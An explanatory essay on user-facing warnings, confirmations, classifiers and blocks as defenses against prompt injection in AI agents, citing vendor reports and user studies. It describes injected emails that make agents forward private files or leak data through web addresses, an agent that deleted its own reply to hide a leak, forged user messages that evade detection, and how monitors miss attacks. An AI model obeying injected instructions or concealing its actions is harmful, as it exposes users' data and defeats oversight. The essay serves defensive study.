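# Warning users about suspicious AI agent actions as a security control

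## AI agents, data theft and the kinds of warning

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it send messages, buy things, delete files or run commands as well as answer questions. It usually works inside its user's own accounts, so anyone who manages to steer it can read the user's mail or spend the user's money. One of the most common defenses used by companies that make agents is to warn the user, through a notice on a help page, an alert during a task or a request to approve the next step. All of these warnings leave part of the system's security to the user. How much protection they give depends on whether they appear at the right moment and what the user then does.

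### How an attacker takes over an agent

A language model on its own only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by writing software that gives it a list of tools and checks its output for requests to use one. Such a request, for instance to search the mailbox for today's messages, is called a tool call. The software carries out the call and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which the model plans, calls a tool, takes in the result, updates its memory and repeats these steps until it reaches the goal. One request from the user can set off a long run of tool calls, and the user may see few of them.

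That growing text exposes the agent to prompt injection, which is text placed in content the agent reads that makes it follow an attacker's instructions instead of the user's. The developer's rules, the user's request and whatever the tools return all reach the model as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments in which a model processes language. Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that models follow instructions wherever they find them and cannot reliably rank them by origin. The name comes from SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by passing data to the database separately from commands, but prompt injection has no complete technical fix.

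Suppose someone asks an AI assistant to summarise the morning's inbox. One email, from a stranger, tells any AI assistant reading it to find the latest tax return in the mailbox and forward it to an address given in the email. The assistant has to open the email to summarise it, which puts the stranger's instruction in the same text as the user's request. The model treats the instruction as part of the task, so it searches for the tax return and forwards it to the attacker, while the user still receives a summary. The instruction can also be hidden from the user, for example in white text on a white background, as Fortune (2025) reported of attacks on AI browsers.

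Real attacks look much like this. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reprints an email that outside security researchers used against ChatGPT in 2025. It reads like a routine follow-up about a restructuring, asks for an employee's name and address, and adds that the reader's assistant has "full authorization" to submit these details to an outside system. The attack worked in half of the tests in which the user had asked for research on the day's emails. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports the company's own tests of an agent released in July 2025. The model resisted 78% of attempts to extract data already in the conversation, but only 67% of attempts in which it first had to fetch the data, as with the tax return. These figures are for the model without the agent's monitors and confirmations, and OpenAI has since withdrawn the product.

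### Three conditions for data theft

An agent that follows an attacker's instructions can do only what its tools allow. Willison names three conditions that together let an attacker steal data: the agent can access private data, is exposed to untrusted content, and can communicate with the outside world. An email tool that can read and send messages meets all three by itself, because the inbox can hold both private documents and the attacker's message, and the tool can send those documents to the attacker.

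Outward communication is the condition that people most easily overlook, because it includes any request for a web address, not just sending mail. An attacker who controls a website can have the agent open an address on that site with the stolen text added to the end, and then read the text in the site's logs. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out that loading an embedded image is enough, so the theft may leave no trace in the conversation. Willison adds that data can also leak when the agent only displays a link and the user clicks it.

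Removing any one condition prevents this kind of theft, but not every harm. An injected instruction to delete a folder or buy a gift card can work without private data or a way to send it out. OpenAI uses two broader terms from conventional security engineering. An attacker needs a source, which is some way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. In data theft, the sink is the channel used to send the data out.

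Each of the three conditions is also something users want. An assistant has to read strangers' emails to summarise an inbox, and it has to send messages to answer them. Makers therefore often leave all three conditions in place and rely on the user to stop the agent before data reaches the sink.

### Four forms of warning, and the block

*A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop* (Cranor, 2008) places security warnings on a scale from passive, such as an icon that changes colour, to active, where the user must deal with the message before continuing the task. For AI agents, it also matters whether the system has found anything wrong. An interrupting alert and a permission prompt may look identical on the screen, but only the alert is a sign that something may be wrong with the particular action.

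| Form | When it appears | Effect on the agent's work |
|---|---|---|
| Passive notice | Once, or permanently on a help page, as a general statement of risk | None |
| Persistent reminder | Throughout a task, or with every response | None; the caution stays in view |
| Interrupting alert | When the system judges a particular action or output suspicious | Work halts until the user decides |
| Permission prompt | At every action of a certain type, suspicious or not | Work halts until the user decides |
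| Block | When the system refuses an action | The action does not happen, and no click overrides the refusal |

Google's help page *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* is a clear example of a passive notice, since users see it only if they open the page. It describes a feature that lets Google's Gemini model carry out tasks in the Chrome browser. Google calls the feature experimental, explains prompt injection in plain words, and tells users that they are "responsible for Gemini's actions during a task". It also names monitoring by the user as the most important protection.

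The best-documented example of a persistent reminder is OpenAI's Watch Mode, which could also pause the agent. According to the OpenAI system card, once ChatGPT agent had entered a sensitive context such as a logged-in mailbox or bank account, Watch Mode stayed on for the rest of the task and paused the agent whenever the user became inactive or left the conversation. OpenAI built the same control into its agentic browser, Atlas, where the user had to keep the sensitive tab open and in view. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) compares this to keeping one's hands on the wheel of a self-driving car. Ars Technica's *We let OpenAI's "Agent Mode" surf the web for us* describes the control appearing while the agent was collecting contacts from a week of the reviewer's email. A label over the page read "Sensitive: ChatGPT will only work while you view the tab." The reviewer found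 that this made the agent less useful to him, since he had wanted to do something else in the meantime.

Watch Mode has largely been discontinued. ChatGPT agent is no longer available, according to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent*, and in *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, OpenAI set 9 August 2026 as the closing date for Atlas. One successor, the cloud browser in ChatGPT Work, is nearly the opposite of Watch Mode, since it runs on a remote computer and continues after the user has closed the laptop. Among current products, Google's auto browse keeps an icon on the tab in which the agent is working. The icon barely counts as a reminder, because it shows where the agent is without cautioning the user about what could go wrong there.

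OpenAI's link check is a current example of an interrupting alert. Before the agent opens a web address by itself, the software looks the address up in an index of public pages, compiled by a separate crawler that has no access to anyone's conversations. An address with a stolen tax number at the end will not be in that index. When an address is missing from the index, the system either directs the agent to another site or shows the user a dialog titled "Check this link is safe". The dialog shows the address and warns that it may pass on information from the conversation, but the user can still open it.

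Permission prompts are the most common form of warning in today's agents. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes two kinds. By default, the cloud browser asks before it visits any new website, and it asks separately before an action that is hard to reverse or that commits the user, such as a booking or a payment. OpenAI calls the requests about actions confirmations. Google's list for auto browse is longer and includes sending communications, submitting web forms and scheduling events. Changing one setting in the cloud browser turns its website prompt into an alert. Under "Always ask", the user reviews every new site, while under "Auto approve", the software reviews the address and pauses only if the address seems unsafe, so an interruption means the software has found a possible problem.

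A block removes the user's choice. Anthropic's *Using Claude in Chrome safely* describes a blocklist that stops Claude, the company's model, from opening certain types of high-risk website in the browser. Developers can also train a model to refuse, but this is weaker because it depends on the model's judgement rather than on a rule that the surrounding software enforces. OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to refuse bank transfers and similar high-stakes financial tasks, and in the company's tests it did so 89% of the time.

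### From the flag to the refusal

A warning of any kind averts harm only if several steps succeed in turn. Cranor built her framework for these steps on an earlier model from research into warnings of all kinds, including those on physical products. The message has to reach the user, who must notice it, attend to it for long enough, understand it and know what to do about it. The user's beliefs and motivation then decide whether they act, and the action itself must succeed. Cranor meant the framework as a checklist for finding where a system fails its users. She deliberately left the relations between its parts loose, and she cautions that people may skip or repeat steps.

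A stricter version is useful for keeping track of evidence. For a dangerous action by an agent, the chance that a warning averts it is roughly:

P(flagged) × P(noticed, given flagged) × P(understood, given noticed) × P(refused, given understood) × P(refusal takes effect in time)

The product simplifies Cranor's framework and does not appear in her paper. In the inbox example, the system must first ask the user about forwarding the tax return. The user must notice the message, understand that a private document is about to go to a stranger, and decline. The refusal must then arrive before the email is sent.

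In a hypothetical case where each of the five stages works 80% of the time, the system flags 80 of 100 dangerous actions. Users notice 64 of those flags, understand 51 and refuse 41 of the actions, 33 of them in time. Two thirds of the attacks succeed even though each stage usually works. Perfecting a single stage would raise the number of attacks stopped from 33 to only 41. To stop 95 of 100 attacks, all five stages would have to work about 99% of the time.

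The arithmetic holds only if each factor counts just the cases that passed the earlier stages, and the last factor counts only refusals. A study that shows people a warning and asks what it means measures understanding among people who were bound to notice it. It doesn't measure how many would notice the warning at work. The product also leaves out users who refuse for the wrong reason. Someone who declines every prompt will stop the tax return without understanding the warning, and will also stop a good deal of legitimate work.

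OpenAI measured how often ChatGPT agent asked for confirmation when it should have. The rate was 91.0% overall, which OpenAI considers an underestimate, and between 99.9% and 100% for financial transactions, changes to permissions and high-stakes messages. OpenAI lists these tests under the agent's own mistakes, so the rate may be lower when an attacker is steering the model. Delegation also makes warnings less effective at the stages that depend on the user. Li and colleagues argue that a person who has handed over a task stops asking "Is this safe?" and starts asking "Is this done?". The last stage can fail even when the user is alert and willing to act. In *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps*, Google advises against scheduling sensitive tasks, because a scheduled action may run while the user is offline and unable to stop it.

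The kinds of warning depend on different steps in this chain. A passive notice does not flag a particular action, so the user has to remember it and later recognise, without help, when it applies. Cranor treats these as separate steps, retention and transfer, and notes that a warning that appears automatically may make transfer unnecessary. A block requires none of the user's steps. At the same invented 80% detection rate, it would prevent 80 attacks, compared with 33 for the warning, provided that the system acts before the data leaves. However, the user cannot override a mistaken block.

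Cranor therefore repeats the advice of warnings specialists to use warnings only as a last resort, for hazards that designers cannot remove. Her example of progress is antivirus software, which once asked users what to do about each infected file and later handled most of them automatically. She also acknowledges that some decisions depend on context that only a person has, such as whether the recipient was expecting an odd attachment. The forwarded tax return could be such a case. The address may belong to the user's new accountant, who asked for the document by phone, leaving no record in the mailbox.

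## How a system decides to show a warning

The system has to show a warning before the user can say whether, for example, a tax return is going to their new accountant. Some warnings are triggered by the type of action or the website, regardless of what the agent is doing there. Other triggers try to detect whether something is wrong by checking an outgoing web address, running a separate classifier or having the agent report anything suspicious. The trigger determines which attacks the user is warned about and how often warnings interrupt harmless work.

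### Types of action and sensitive websites

The simplest trigger is a list of action types. If the agent is about to use a tool on the list, the software asks the user first, without examining what the action is for. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked by default before it ran a command or changed a file, until the company changed the default on several plans in August 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that asking this way led to dozens or hundreds of decisions a day.

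If the software enforces the list, this trigger catches every action of the listed types. It misses unlisted types and anything the user has exempted. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules cover a whole programming language, such as Python. Since a Python script can run almost any command, Anthropic regards such a rule as nearly the same as allowing everything. The company's browser agent limits such exemptions. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, a user who has chosen to always allow actions on a site still gets a prompt before the agent downloads a file, enters potentially sensitive information or grants an authorization.

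In some agents, the model has to recognise that an action needs approval. OpenAI trained Operator, the predecessor of ChatGPT agent, to ask before it completed a purchase or sent an email. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) reports a test on 607 tasks in 20 risky categories, in which the model asked in 92% of the cases that called for it. For a later version built on a newer model, OpenAI (2025) reports 94%, and 100% for financial transactions. These figures account for missed confirmations but don't measure how often users had to approve something harmless. An attacker who steers the model may also stop it from asking, just as they may get around trained refusals.

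A system can also use a list of websites to decide when to show a warning. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a fixed list of sensitive sites, including banking and medical ones, that Chrome's agent may not open without the user's confirmation. Chrome also asks before the agent signs in with a saved password. For purchases, payments and messages, Parker says only that the agent "will try to pause", presumably because software has to recognise those steps on websites that all look different.

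A fixed list of sites is predictable, and text in an email cannot create an exception to it. But it covers only the sites someone thought to include. Anthropic, whose browser agent asks before it opens financial sites, says that its lists are unlikely to be complete. Even a complete list would miss a theft that uses only ordinary websites. It would also trigger a warning whenever a user deliberately sends the agent to a bank's website, so the number of warnings depends more on the user's tasks than on the danger.

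### OpenAI's link check

The link check introduced earlier is more selective, since it examines the exact address that the agent is about to open. OpenAI considered a list of trusted websites instead, but found that many trusted sites have links that redirect to other sites, so an attacker could route the agent through such a link. A strict list would also produce frequent false alarms, which OpenAI expects would train people to click through warnings.

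The check looks for the address in the index of public pages, because an address that is already there probably wasn't built from this user's secrets. It does not search the address itself for private data. OpenAI also applies the check to searches and page visits in Deep Research, ChatGPT's tool for long research tasks. Small applications that ChatGPT builds run in a closed environment that asks for consent when it detects unexpected communication.

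An address can be missing from the index for harmless reasons. OpenAI's *ChatGPT generated links* gives the example of a user who wants to buy a car and receives a link to a search page for cars in London. The link is useful because it includes the user's location, which it also reveals to the car site. Some websites also ask OpenAI not to catalogue them, and ChatGPT then requests confirmation for every link to those sites, so a warning about such a link is hardly evidence of an attack. OpenAI says attacks rarely get as far as this check, but it does not publish how often users see the dialog.

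The check also covers only web addresses. OpenAI states that it does not make a page's content trustworthy or stop a site from manipulating the user. A tax return attached to an email never becomes part of a web address, so the check does not examine it. Addresses that pass the check could, in principle, still leak a password if an attacker published one page for each letter of the alphabet, waited for the crawler to index them, and had the agent open them in an order that spelled out the password. *Silent Egress* (2026) tested a related attack that splits the stolen data across several requests. Splitting the data can defeat simple defenses that inspect each request separately, but it also made the attack less reliable.

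### Classifiers that read the page or the action

A classifier is a model that sorts its input into categories, here suspicious and harmless. Its input can be what the agent reads or what the agent is about to do.

Operator had a classifier of the first type. It read a screenshot of the current page, paused the agent if it detected a likely prompt injection, and asked the user whether to continue. OpenAI tested it on 77 attacks from sessions with hired attackers. It caught 99% of them, missing one borderline case that Operator didn't fall for. OpenAI says that after one session turned up new attacks, it raised the detection rate from 79% to 99% within a day. The repair was fast, but the classifier had been missing about a fifth of the attacks in the test until someone discovered them.

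Attacks without suspicious wording are much harder to detect. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, built 4,200 pairs of business emails that differ in a single clause. Both emails in one pair deliver a redlined supplier agreement. One falsely claims that company rules have already authorized the recipient's email assistant to send acknowledgements, while the other says only that an automated reply would be fine. Neither contains phrases such as "ignore all instructions". On these emails, two versions of Prompt Guard, Meta's injection classifier, scored 0.43 and 0.59 on AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random attack as more suspicious than a random harmless email. Guessing would score 0.5.

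*The Framing Gap* (2026) seems to contradict this result, reporting a dedicated detector that flagged every attack in its test and raised no false alarms. However, those attacks were reworded instructions to leak a secret, so the detector could look for an instruction that did not belong. A false claim of authority in a routine email contains much less for it to detect. OpenAI similarly says that filters on incoming content usually miss fully developed attacks, because spotting one amounts to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

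A classifier that reads the proposed action avoids part of this problem. Even if the email is convincing, the action is still to send a tax return to an unfamiliar address. The classifier must still judge whether the user agreed to that, which is also difficult. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that in most of the misses the company examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as authorized.

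Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also prove that some of these errors are unavoidable. Suppose an email says that the user has promised the accountant a tax return. The claim may be true or an attacker may have invented it, and the system has exactly the same information in both cases. Their theorem concerns whether the agent acts, but the reasoning also applies to warnings. If the system warns with probability q in one case, it must do the same in the other. It therefore misses the attack with probability 1 − q and raises a false alarm with probability q. These probabilities always add up to 1, so a better classifier cannot reduce the total.

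The theorem does not show that every agent will face such pairs. The ambiguity disappears if the system can verify the claim, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian list consulting the user as one way to do so. This is a good reason to keep some warnings even if classifiers improve a lot, at least where the user knows the answer.

### The agent's own report

Instead of using a separate classifier, a developer can instruct the agent itself to raise a warning when it reads something suspicious. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested this on 4,300 emails containing injections written for a public hacking challenge. They asked two models to summarise the emails and to raise a "SECURITY ALERT" about suspicious content. The models were LLaMA-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, and SecAlign-70B, the same model with additional training to resist prompt injection.

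Neither model sent any emails for the attackers, but LLaMA flagged 89.8% of the injections and SecAlign only 54.6%, so SecAlign left about 1,500 more attacks unreported. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that SecAlign's training makes the model engage less with outside content, even when the user has asked it to. SecAlign's user loses no data in this test but often does not learn that a stranger is targeting the mailbox, which matters if the user later gives a weaker agent access to it.

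The comparison covers only two closely related models, neither of which is a current commercial system. It also counts only emails that contained an attack, so a model that raised an alert on every email would have scored 100%.

I worry more that self-reporting tends to fail when the user needs it, because an agent that mistakes an attacker's instruction for a legitimate one has no reason to report it.

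Another experiment in the same paper targeted an email assistant running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose user had not authorized it to send anything. An attacking model rewrote its email for up to 15 rounds, using the assistant's responses as feedback. The original emails worked in 0.67% of cases, and the rewritten ones worked in 96.7% of 150 scenarios. In one example, the assistant identified the original email as a prompt injection, but the rewritten email quoted a forged earlier message from the user, which the assistant accepted as the user's own instruction. The developers had instructed the assistant to act without asking, so the experiment does not measure how well a confirmation would have worked.

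### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Take a million actions, 100 of them harmful, and a detector that catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It raises 90 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than 1% of its warnings are right. If it wrongly flags only 0.01% of harmless actions, there are about 100 false alarms, and 47% of the warnings are right. All of these inputs are invented, but the calculation works for any others:

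share of warnings that are right = r × p ÷ (r × p + f × (1 − p))

When harmful actions are rare, catching more of them barely raises the share of warnings that are right. If 100 out of a million actions are harmful, a detector that catches all 100 but also flags 1% of the harmless actions will raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 1% of its warnings will be right. For half of the warnings to be right, the false-alarm rate (the share of harmless actions that are flagged) has to be about as low as the share of all actions that are harmful.

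OpenAI reports that Operator's monitor flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, a false-alarm rate of 0.34%. Anthropic measured a false-alarm rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real actions for Claude Code's classifier, which usually blocks an action rather than asking the user. The classifier caught 94.3% of artificial attempts at data theft. The table applies these rates to the same invented million actions, treating each of Operator's screens as one action. Its first row assumes a permission prompt for every action.

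| Trigger | Harmful actions caught | False-alarm rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt for every action | 100% | 100% | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| Invented detector | 90% | 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Anthropic's classifier | 94.3% | 0.4% | 94 | 4,000 | 2.3% |
| OpenAI's Operator monitor | 99% | 0.34% | 99 | 3,356 | 2.9% |
| Better invented detector | 90% | 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |

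OpenAI also states that 90% of the monitor's alarms on its test set were correct. This is consistent with the table because attacks made up a large part of that set, and an agent browsing ordinary websites encounters far fewer. The rate of attacks depends on what an agent reads, and it may be much higher than the table assumes for an agent that handles mail from strangers.

False-alarm rates also vary with the task. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* gives a second-hand summary of an independent test of Claude Code on deliberately ambiguous instructions. The system wrongly stopped 19.8% of the harmless actions and missed 81.0% of the harmful ones. Reports of no false alarms need large samples to support them. A detector that flags none of 300 harmless cases could still have a true false-alarm rate of about 1%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below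 0.01%, a tester would need roughly 30,000 harmless cases with no false alarms.

The same arithmetic makes it hard to judge a detector by how often it fires. At Gusto, a payroll software company, about 10% of Claude Code sessions include at least one refusal by the classifier, which Anthropic takes as evidence that it is "doing real work". But with a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per action, a session of 25 harmless actions would have about a 10% chance of a refusal, so a classifier could produce Gusto's figure without stopping any real dangers.

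### Before or after the act

A warning can prevent harm only if it appears before the agent acts. Operator asked for confirmation before acting. In one of OpenAI's examples, the agent drafts an email and asks whether to send it, so if the user refuses, there is nothing to undo. The link check also runs before the request goes out.

Chrome's work log gives the user less time to intervene. Parker describes it as a list of the agent's steps that the user can follow as they happen, with the option to pause or stop the task. The user may be able to interrupt a purchase that takes several minutes, but a single web request finishes before anyone can read its entry.

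Checks on the agent's final reply come later still, and the reply may contain no trace of the attack. *Silent Egress* tested an assistant that automatically loaded previews of links. Attackers could trigger an unwanted request about 89% of the time while the assistant gave a normal answer, and checks on that answer missed 95.0% of the successful attacks. Monitoring network traffic worked much better and raised no false alarms in the control runs. But a monitor that only records traffic detects the theft only after the data has left. To prevent the theft, the software would have to hold the request until the user decides whether to allow it.

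Warning as early as possible also has a drawback, because an alert about a suspicious page appears before the agent has proposed any action, when it might still ignore the attack. This was true of every email that the two models flagged in the security-alert test. Operator's final model followed the attacker's instructions in 23% of 31 scenarios, all of which had worked on earlier versions. A warning just before the action is more useful, because the system can then tell the user what is about to happen while the user can still stop it.

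A late warning can still help if the user can reverse the damage. OpenAI ran Operator without safeguards on 100 typical tasks and found 13 errors. Users could have undone eight of them within minutes. The other five, including an email sent to the wrong person, were harder or impossible to reverse, or potentially severe. Data theft usually belongs in this second group. A user who learns of the theft quickly can change a leaked password before the attacker uses it, but cannot make a leaked tax return private again.

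## Whether users notice that something is wrong

A warning can appear in time to prevent harm and still fail because the user doesn't see it or doesn't connect it with the agent's actions. Li and colleagues measured how often this happens in a study of 303 people whose agents were secretly working for an attacker. Other studies tested whether people could spot a manipulative web page or flawed code without a dedicated warning. In most of these tests, most people missed the problem, and many of them were confident that nothing was wrong.

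### The HAT-Lab experiment

Li and colleagues built HAT-Lab, a platform on which people do realistic tasks with an agent that the researchers have compromised. Each participant did three of nine tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, comparing ride prices or answering email. The session took about 40 minutes, and participants learned its real purpose only afterwards. Most used AI tools frequently or every day, and 39% worked in IT or other technical jobs.

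Five of the tasks used prompt injection. In one, a hidden note in a résumé made the agent overrate a candidate. The other four attacks targeted the agent's memory or its tools. In the email task, the agent sent personal information to the attacker, then deleted the attacker's message and its own reply. The attacks worked in 98.9% of trial runs with GPT-4o, the OpenAI model behind the agents, so almost every participant faced a successful attack.

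Each participant saw only one form of warning. The passive notice was a disclaimer at the start of the experiment. The persistent reminder was an icon and a short caution next to every response. The interrupting alert was a dialog that appeared when the agent's output was suspicious and halted the work until the user acknowledged it.

The researchers then asked each participant whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable in the agent's output. They counted both "yes" and "unsure" as sensing the attack. Participants who gave either answer also described what had seemed wrong, so the researchers could count how many had correctly identified the attack.

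Participants sensed something unusual in 8.6% of cases with the disclaimer, 20.0% with the reminder and 25.0% with the alert. They correctly identified it in 2.7% of cases with the disclaimer and 17.2% with the alert. Li and colleagues call the first measure "perception" but sometimes use the same word for the second, stricter one, so their paper appears to give two perception rates for the same warning.

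The disclaimer did badly mainly because only 24% of the participants who received it noticed it. One participant explained that they were "more focused on solving problems". By the time the agent did anything harmful, the disclaimer was no longer on the screen.

The paper also reports its group sizes as 101, 103 and 99 in one place and as 183, 60 and 60 in another. The published rates fit only the second set, and only if they are shares of tasks rather than of people. For example, 60 people doing three tasks each do 180 tasks in total, and 45 detections in 180 tasks is exactly 25.0%. The counts in this table are reconstructed the same way.

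| Warning | Tasks | Sensed something unusual | Technical professionals | Other users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer at the start | 549 | 47 (8.6%) | 6.8% | 9.6% |
| Persistent reminder | 180 | 36 (20.0%) | 18.4% | 21.5% |
| Interrupting alert | 180 | 45 (25.0%) | 22.2% | 26.5% |

Li and colleagues rank the alert clearly ahead of the reminder, but it produced only nine more detections, and a gap of that size would occur by chance about one time in four even if the two worked equally well. Both outperformed the disclaimer by far more than chance would explain. That advantage could still partly reflect differences between the groups, because random assignment to three equal groups would almost never put 183 people in one of them.

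The experiment had no group without a warning, so it can't show whether the disclaimer helped. But three quarters of the people who received the disclaimer overlooked it, so as a group they were probably similar to an unwarned group.

The bigger problem is that every task contained an attack, so there is no way to tell how many people would have answered "unsure" about harmless output just because a dialog had appeared. Whether people could correctly say what was wrong is better evidence that they noticed the attack. When they sensed something, they could do this about a third of the time with the disclaimer and more than two thirds of the time with the alert, although the alert's wording may have given them part of the answer.

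Neither measure shows whether harm was prevented, because someone can feel uneasy about the agent's choice of candidate and still accept it. HAT-Lab provides evidence about whether users noticed a problem and some evidence about whether they understood it, but none about whether they refused.

The procedure may even have inflated the detection rates. A sample questionnaire reveals the attack just after asking whether the participant noticed anything. If participants filled in such a form after each task, they started the second and third tasks knowing that someone had tampered with the first.

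### Why alerts helped with some tasks and not others

The alert worked far better on some tasks than on others. Li and colleagues single out four.

| Task | Sensed with disclaimer | Sensed with alert | What the user could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 9.8% | 50% | Whether the cited sources were real |
| Cover letters | 6.3% | 40% | An odd spelling in the letter itself |
| Ride prices | 7.9% | 15% | The competitor's true price, found elsewhere |
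| Email | 9.3% | 15% | A reply that the agent had already deleted |

They attribute this to the effort of checking. An alert gets people to stop, but they still have to find out whether anything is wrong. Looking up a citation or rereading a letter is easy. Checking a ride price is harder because people have to look up the same fare outside the agent's answer, and many will guess and carry on instead.

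In the email task, the agent had removed the evidence, so even a user who patiently went through the mailbox would have found nothing wrong. The effort of checking may therefore not be the main obstacle. An alert can help in such a case only if it appears before the agent sends the reply, or if it shows the user what the agent sent and to whom.

These percentages come from few people. If the 60 people who saw the alert were spread evenly over the tasks, each percentage in that column is based on about 20 people, so 15% means three people. The two easy tasks together had 18 detections in 40 attempts and the two hard ones had six, which is a convincing difference. But the rise from 9.3% to 15% in the email task may be chance, which is unfortunate because that task is the closest of the nine to the theft of a tax return.

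Knowing that a task was risky did not make people much better at spotting an attack. Participants rated the medical task, in which the agent exaggerated a patient's depression score, as the most serious of the nine, at 4.33 out of 5, but they sensed the attack in 7.3% of cases. People who had said beforehand that they were good at spotting AI errors detected 8.04% of attacks, compared with 8.89% for the less confident, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

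### Whether expertise helps

Technical professionals did slightly worse than other users with every form of warning. The gap was clearest in two programming tasks, where they noticed 0.0% and 9.1% of the attacks, while other users noticed 8.1% and 13.5%. Li and colleagues call this the "Expert's Paradox". They think experts focus on the quality of the agent's output and assume the agent produced it honestly.

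This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Across all three warnings, technical professionals sensed about 12% of attacks and other users about 15%. Chance alone would produce a gap that large roughly one time in five. The researchers also say that they gave the programming and medical tasks to people with relevant backgrounds, so the technical professionals may have faced harder attacks. A separate comparison by education is statistically stronger, but a degree is not the same as technical skill. The detection rate was 4.64% among people with a master's degree or doctorate and 10.68% among the rest.

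A study of flawed code suggests the opposite. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six Python programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it contained an error that made the automatic checks fail, with a comment pointing to the problem. In the last two, it had a silent defect, which broke one of the requirements but passed the checks. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

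Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. Beginners fixed 16.7%, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but one would expect the rate to rise with programming experience. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

The two results may be compatible. Programming skill helps when the mistake is in the code, as it was here, but helps less when an attacker has planted a false recommendation in the agent's source material. In one HAT-Lab task, the agent recommended a malicious software package with a name similar to that of a real one. A programmer can understand every line of code that uses such a package without knowing that the package is fake.

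### Where checking breaks down

Dissanayake and colleagues also traced what participants did before they accepted a silent defect. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants went beyond the compulsory checks, for instance by running the code again or asking the agent to review it. But only 35 cases produced evidence that could have exposed the defect. Participants recognised the defect in 30 of those cases and repaired it in 26. They fixed only two others, through less targeted checks or by reading the code.

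One task shows why ordinary checking often did not help. The agent had to calculate what gym members owed, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example supplied with the task would not reveal this. A participant had to think of testing a charge with an equal refund and recognize that the total should be zero.

People who failed to find a defect rarely suspected that they had missed one. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 failures. One participant said of the two sets of tests, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". Security alerts could easily create the same false confidence, since users who rely on them to signal danger may assume that an action is safe when no alert appears.

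A visible failure made people more careful, at least briefly. Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came immediately after a task with failed checks, but in only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. If it holds up, an alert about one action will do little to keep the user attentive a few actions later.

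The effect of feedback may last longer. After the first three tasks, participants saw how well their solutions had performed, and their success with silent defects then rose from 27.8% to 51.4%. They didn't check more often in the second half, but their checks were better targeted. Some of the improvement could have come from practice, and a second round of what was obviously a test may have made people suspicious. The defects were also ordinary programming errors, not attacks, and a real attacker has reason to hide the evidence better.

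### More trust after a warning

A warning that fails to expose an attack can leave the user worse off. Li and colleagues found that people who missed the attacks often trusted AI more at the end of the experiment. Their trust tended to rise more if they had seen reminders or alerts than if they had seen only the disclaimer. One IT professional said that the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". Such users seem to have taken the warning as proof that the system was protecting them.

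Worryingly, the people who most needed to become suspicious became more relaxed. But among people who had a reminder or an alert and noticed an attack, over 90% said they would be more careful in future. *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) similarly describes people becoming more cautious when they encounter deceptive output from language models, but more trusting when they see the technology's advantages.

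The trust finding is weaker than it sounds because participants reported their own trust after three tasks. An agent that quickly finishes someone's work may gain their trust with or without a warning. The finding also doesn't show what participants would do the next time an agent asked for their approval. Still, the comparison with the disclaimer group suggests that the warnings themselves had some effect on trust.

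User satisfaction is a poor measure of whether an alert works. Li and colleagues report that people who received the interrupting alert rated the experience highly, and conclude that users appreciate the interruption. But people who missed the attack rated the experience as more pleasant (4.59 out of 5) than those who noticed an attack (3.96).

Participants also chose real-time warnings more often than any other option from a list of possible protections, with 61.1% selecting them. Only 31.7% chose keeping data and permissions separate between applications, which would protect them even if they noticed nothing.

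### Watching an agent without a warning

OpenAI's Watch Mode relied on users to follow the agent's work and step in if it went wrong. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied a similar arrangement in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*. They built 16 websites, each with one manipulative design, such as a box already ticked to share the user's data or a sign-up form that only looked compulsory. Like prompt injections, these designs steer an agent against its user's interests.

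Each of the 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's agent Operator on the other eight. To supervise, they watched a recording that showed the agent's plan in one panel and its actions in another. Letting the recording run counted as approval, and skipping it counted as an objection. The researchers did not tell participants that the study was about manipulation.

Overall, people avoided the manipulation more often when supervising than when working alone. The study's table shows an improvement on ten of the websites, no change on four and a decline on two, although the text reports an improvement on 14. The largest gain was for the ticked box, which 33.3% of people avoided when working alone and 80% when supervising.

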